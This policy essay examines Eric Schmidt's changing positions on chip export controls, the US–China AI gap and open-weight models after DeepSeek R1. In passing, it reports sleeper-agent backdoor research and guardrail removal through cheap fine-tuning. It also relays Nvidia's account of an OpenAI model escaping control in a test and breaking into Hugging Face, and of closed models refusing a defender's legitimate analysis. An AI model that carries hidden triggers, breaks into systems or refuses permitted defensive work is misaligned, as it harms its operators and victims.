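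Schmidt's view of the controls has changed repeatedly, as has his estimate of the lead. In November 2024 he spoke as if they had stopped working. In September 2025 he said that they had slowed China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in every area), while Chinese companies excelled at practical applications. At the May 2026 expo he said that he had strongly favored the policy and that it seemed to have worked but was "largely beginning to not work". Later that month he spoke with the economist Alan Blinder at Princeton, in an event listed by the university's economic policy centre (GCEPS, 2026). ZN.ua's *Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року*, an account of a conversation between the two men, reports that he again put China half a year behind and presents the export limits as a failure.

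### Independent measures of the gap

Schmidt's 2026 estimate is close to what outside researchers have found. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. It compared models on an index combining many benchmarks and measured how long China took to reach each level of performance. By that measure, the two or three years that Schmidt gave in 2024 was too long, and it was fair to describe China that November as "very close behind" but not as "caught up."

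Stanford's 2025 AI Index shows a sharper narrowing. On a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This supports Schmidt's change of mind, but ordinary users' preferences are a poor measure of which model can finish a long programming task.

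The size of the gap also depends on the type of AI. A June 2026 Brookings podcast opened with President Trump's remark that "We are leading China by a lot." Its speakers put the United States ahead in large models that carry out complex tasks as agents, and China ahead in physical AI such as robots. Schmidt makes a similar distinction when he praises China's speed in deploying AI, so his six-month estimate should not be applied to the whole field.

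### Whether the controls still bind

Some analysts accept that the gap is small but still think chips hold China back. *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models*, StationLM's summary of a podcast, puts Chinese open-weight models five to six months behind, down from a previous gap of 12 to 18 months. As the title indicates, Schneider, who writes about Chinese technology, thinks computing power matters more than the models. A laboratory with few chips can study published methods and approach the performance of the best models of a few months earlier. It still needs many chips to serve hundreds of millions of users or to run the experiments that produce the next advance.

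Heads of Chinese laboratories have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. His account is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's December 2025 emphasis on scarce capital, at least for DeepSeek, which had hedge fund backing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to constraints on their industry and partly to Beijing's priorities.

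The gap in months does not show whether the controls worked, because that depends on where China would be if it could have bought every chip it wanted, which nobody can observe. If China would have drawn level in 2024 without the controls, they have preserved a small but real lead. If it would be about where it is now, American companies have given up sales for nothing. The controls may also have encouraged the self-reliance and efficiency that now make them less effective, a possibility raised on the Brookings podcast.

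The commission aimed for a lead in chips, and by that standard the policy looks better. At the end of 2025 TSMC was starting mass production at the 2-nanometre generation, while SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was making its best chips somewhere between the 7- and 5-nanometre generations. The gap was at least two generations, although Taiwan deserves much of the credit. The commissioners had expected such a gap to constrain Chinese AI, and it probably has, but it did not produce a similarly long lead in AI models.

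A lead also depends on more than chips. Fortune (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the past year. More were still arriving than leaving. Export controls cannot make up for researchers who stay away, and the commission had not intended them to. Its proposed principles for technology policy began with the statement that controls would not replace investment and innovation.

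Schmidt has given conflicting accounts of how much six months matters. At Harvard in 2024 he said that even a few months' difference could "get amplified", because the first country to build AI scientists would make discoveries much faster than its rivals. At the May 2026 expo he called six months "a nanosecond" in his world. The country six months ahead could pull away if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. If progress continues to depend on methods that other laboratories can copy, China could stay six months behind for years, with access to nearly everything the United States had half a year earlier.

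## After DeepSeek: Schmidt's case for American open-source AI

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. To train it, DeepSeek gave an existing model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model attempted each problem several times, and the training software strengthened whatever had produced the better attempts. DeepSeek described the method in a paper and let anyone download the weights. It also released smaller models trained on R1's output. The smallest could run on a modern iPhone, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Open-Source AI and the Future* (2025). DeepSeek did not release its training data, as Goldman noted in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (2025).

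According to *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, R1 performed nearly as well as o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI sold but did not let customers download, at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs. The $5.6 million figure that newspapers often quoted covered only the final training run of the model underlying R1, leaving out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia lost about 17 percent of its market value on 27 January. CSIS rejected the popular comparison with Sputnik and pointed out that three other Chinese laboratories had announced strong models at about the same time. Tim Fist, a technology-policy researcher, told a House committee that R1 caught Washington off guard even though DeepSeek had published its research and its use of American chips was no secret.

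### The Washington Post article

On 28 January Schmidt and the AI researcher Dhaval Adjodah published an opinion article in The Washington Post that described DeepSeek's rise as "a turning point" in the global AI race. A Chinese company had shown it could compete with the American giants using fewer resources. Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025) reports that in response they wanted to see more American open-source AI, more investment in infrastructure such as Stargate, and leading laboratories sharing their training methods.

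Only the request for open-source AI requires anyone to release a model. Stargate is a data-centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced a week earlier, with a planned budget of $500 billion. It could make American AI stronger without making it more open, because OpenAI keeps its best models closed. Sharing training methods is closer to the open publication that the commission defended in 2021, but that defence concerned university science, while Schmidt and Adjodah were asking companies to give away trade secrets.

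Put together from the article and from interviews that Schmidt gave over the following year, the argument has five steps:

1. Free models spread furthest.
2. The country whose models spread furthest gains influence.
3. The leading American models are closed, and the leading Chinese models are open.
4. Western universities need open models to do science.
5. The United States should therefore fund open models of its own.

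In a February 2025 interview with the Financial Times, relayed by Slashdot in *Ex-Google Chief Warns West To Focus On Open-Source AI*, Schmidt said that most of the top American language models were closed and that the West risked losing to China unless it built open ones. He argued that universities might be unable to afford the closed models, in which case discoveries would not happen there.

### From a warning to a forecast

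Schmidt sounded friendlier in China, where he talked with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) reported that business leaders there called for more cooperation and praised open-source models for invigorating AI innovation.

Two months later, on the All-In podcast, he presented the same openness as a competitive threat. Benzinga reported him saying that China was competing with open weights and open training data, which made its models easier for the rest of the world to adopt. But R1's training data, at least, was not open. That autumn, on the Moonshots podcast, he predicted that countries without Western budgets would end up using Chinese models because they were free, even if they were not the best. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that Europe would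 also do so unless it paid for its own models.

At the Washington expo in May 2026, Schmidt said he liked the United States having a real competitor but disliked China's focus on promoting open-source AI, because it left the technology largely outside American control, or anyone's (ITHome carried the remark in Chinese). This is an odd objection, since it also applies to the open American models he wants more of. If Meta releases a model in California and a company in Shenzhen downloads it, the US government has no more control over that copy than over a copy of R1. Open American models could win users from Chinese ones, but they would not restore American control over the technology.

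By October, Schmidt was predicting that most countries would use Chinese models. He cited their cost and how quickly China puts AI to use, China Daily reported. He also said that China was not America's enemy and that the competition was not zero-sum. If so, it is less clear why Americans should worry about a Kenyan hospital using a Chinese model.

### Whether free models win users and influence

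The claim that free models spread furthest is true mainly of developers and businesses. a16z, a venture capital firm with investments across AI, cites research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent and saved consumers $25 billion. But a free model still needs chips to run on and engineers to maintain it. For a small ministry, a subscription to a closed chatbot may cost less than servers. Closed services have also attracted hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

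Businesses that use AI heavily have more to gain, and some of them are American. *记者手记丨中国AI模型促使美国业界更重视开源生态* (Wu, 2026) described growing US adoption of Chinese models. Wu writes for Xinhua, a state agency with an interest in publicising this, but much of the evidence comes from the Western press. The Associated Press had found the latest models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot almost as intelligent as those of OpenAI and its peers, and much cheaper to use. The Wall Street Journal had reported that American companies were choosing different models for different tasks instead of using a closed model for everything. Schmidt had expected poorer countries to choose Chinese models for their price, and American firms were doing the same.

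Schmidt's own career offers a precedent for gaining influence by giving software away. Google released Android for free while he was chief executive, and it became the most widely used operating system in the world. But Google's influence over Android phones comes largely from its app store and the services it licenses to manufacturers, whereas a company that downloads a model's weights can cut all contact with the developer. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid, and DeepSeek had no way to stop it.

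Few users will go to that trouble, so most will live with the developer's choices about which topics to avoid and which tools to support. Fist raised a more troubling possibility with the House committee. Anthropic's researchers had trained "sleeper agent" models that behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain date or signs that an American organisation is using them. Fist wanted the National Science Foundation to expand its open-source security programme to deal with such problems. Nobody has shown that a Chinese laboratory has planted such behaviour in a released model, but the risk is a better reason for wanting a trustworthy American alternative than a general appeal to influence.

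The contrast between closed American models and open Chinese ones is accurate for the leading models, with exceptions. Meta had been releasing the weights of its Llama models since 2023, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. The Chinese models are also less open than Schmidt suggested. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that few developers anywhere share their training data and code along with the weights.

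### Universities and public money

Martin Casado, an investor at a16z, told a Senate forum that academic researchers often cannot afford to train a large model and would be shut out of the field without open models. With the weights, a graduate student can examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it on protein data and rerun an experiment years later on the same system. A customer who only sends questions to a closed model cannot examine its internal calculations, and the company may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the work.

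Some research requires a model's training data as well as its weights. If a model solves a difficult chemistry problem, a scientist without the training data cannot easily tell whether it reasoned its way to the answer or had seen it before. R1, which was released without its training data, is little better than a closed model for this purpose. For research that requires only weights, an American professor can already download R1. Universities' need for open models therefore justifies building American ones only if professors have reason to distrust the Chinese ones, or if Chinese companies might stop releasing them.

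The hardest practical question is who pays for open models. A company that gives away its weights cannot stop competitors from hosting the model and charging less. DeepSeek had a hedge fund to finance its work, and Meta has its advertising business. Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI*, written soon after R1 appeared, warned that open-source AI was here to stay but would not necessarily be American. The post also acknowledged contradictions in its treatment of motives and costs, and took them as a sign of how hard the subject is. An article for Brookings argues that the greatest potential threat to American leadership is new policy that impedes open-weight developers. Leaving developers alone would cost much less than Schmidt's proposal, but it would not fund any models.

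Washington did put some money into open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build models for scientists with open data and code as well as open weights. Such models meet the universities' need better than R1 does, though the sum is tiny compared with Stargate's budget.

### What open release gives away

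At the Senate hearing in February 2021, Schmidt had said that China would immediately adopt anything invented in open-source AI. In 2023, at an event covered by the Harvard Gazette (2023), he still described Chinese developers as relying on other people's open-source models, and said they were struggling to find enough Chinese-language data to improve them.

Later events confirmed his view. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence work. DeepSeek built two of its small R1 models on Llama. The commissioners had wanted laboratories to protect trained models from theft, but Meta was making its models freely available.

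The 2025 argument depends on the same mechanism, since people adopt what they can get for free. When American models were well ahead, releasing one gave Chinese engineers something they lacked. Once they had R1 and Alibaba's Qwen, they would learn much less from an American model of similar quality, while it might still win users in Jakarta or Warsaw. That answers the 2021 objection only for models no better than China's own. An American model would probably have to be better than the Chinese ones to win many users, and then it would help Chinese developers too.

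Open release also lets users remove safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. But anyone with an open model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and in 2023 researchers did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his statement to a Senate forum that November, Schmidt wrote that a sophisticated attacker could apparently remove guardrails easily. He called the spread of cheap, powerful models "a large-scale proliferation problem". NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported his concern that malicious actors could use open-source models to synthesise deadly viruses.

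### *Superintelligence Strategy* and the limit on release

Five weeks after the Washington Post article, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out when developers should withhold weights. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper is best known for its theory that great powers will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from seizing a monopoly on advanced AI. Fortune (2025) made the paper sound closer to the article than it is by summarising it as a call for transparency and broadly distributed research and mentioning Schmidt's earlier support for open source.

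Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that releasing weights has "clear benefits" and can help safety research. They want developers to decide by weighing costs and benefits each time, without "an ideological commitment that weights should always be public". Release is irreversible, and they list four dangers:

- Users can retrain a model on dangerous material, such as virology papers.
- They can strip out its safeguards.
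- Nobody can monitor what they do with it.
- Later improvements can give it abilities that testers did not see before release.

The paper calls it irresponsible to release a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. It says developers who suspect a model has such abilities should test it thoroughly and have independent experts assess the risk before any release. It also proposes an international agreement against releasing models that match expert virologists, and its conclusion adds that advanced cyberattack ability is also grounds for restriction. It dismisses a hands-off strategy, which includes continuing to release advanced American weights openly, as "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy".

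The paper favors spreading a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. It argues that biology favors attackers, because a virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a cure. It also argues that power grids and water systems are vulnerable, because their operators can take years to install software fixes.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang are less worried about China obtaining model weights than Schmidt was in 2021. They want companies to secure weights against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but they consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. They argue that trying would require removing the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, which would drive talent abroad. They think publicly releasing a model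 capable of creating bioweapons may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are more likely than a superpower to use it for that purpose.

Schmidt can therefore support both texts without contradiction if the United States funds open models below the danger line and keeps those above it closed. He had already proposed capability thresholds in his 2023 statement. But an American open model strong enough to compete with DeepSeek's successors could soon reach that line. The paper reported in March 2025 that some leading systems without biological safeguards already outperformed experts on numerous virology tests, and Schmidt later estimated that open models trailed the leaders by months.

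Test scores do not prove that a model can help a novice build a weapon. Developers can leave virology out of the training data, but the paper warns that users can put it back. A limit that only Americans followed would also leave the most capable open models to China. In September 2026, as President Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to discuss AI safety, Hall wrote in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

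### The industry letter of July 2026

American technology companies defended open models in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter with more than 200 signatories. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

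An incident that month supported their point about defense. According to Nvidia's account, which Wu relays, an OpenAI model got out of control during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with closed models, but the models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own machines and responded in time. Nvidia concluded that cyber defense needs open frontier models. Closed developers could also solve the problem by verifying defenders' identities and giving them fuller access, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for virologists, but Hugging Face needed help at once.

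The letter does not mention biology, where its case is weaker. Hospitals cannot protect patients against a new virus the way companies patch servers. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Hendrycks and colleagues want testing before release. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, it would be too late to recall the weights by the time harm had been demonstrated.

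The signatories also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, but condemned unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. In January 2025, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. If Chinese developers can learn from a closed model by querying it, keeping its weights secret protects less than it seems to, which helps Schmidt's case.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they keep their best models closed. Signing required little of them, since the letter leaves each company free to decide what to release. Anthropic did not sign. In August, Cankao Xiaoxi's *美国AI业界人士：中国开放模型更有利于维护AI安全* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that a growing number of Americans in the AI industry considered Chinese open-weight models better for safety than closed ones, contrary to Anthropic's view that open models endanger society.

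### Schmidt's stakes in open and closed companies

Schmidt has invested in companies that would gain from his proposals. His 2023 statement said mid-tier models were often open, named Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's 7B, and referred to "many other companies in which I am an investor". Earlier that year he had joined the first funding round of Mistral, a French company. In October 2025 he was among the investors who put $2 billion into Reflection AI, an American start-up that wants to build open models to rival DeepSeek's. Mistral and Reflection both signed the industry letter, and cheaper computing power for start-ups would help companies like them.

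He also invested in Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, so he has had a stake in a leading closed developer. Even so, when he asks for public money for open models, he should say which of his companies might receive it.
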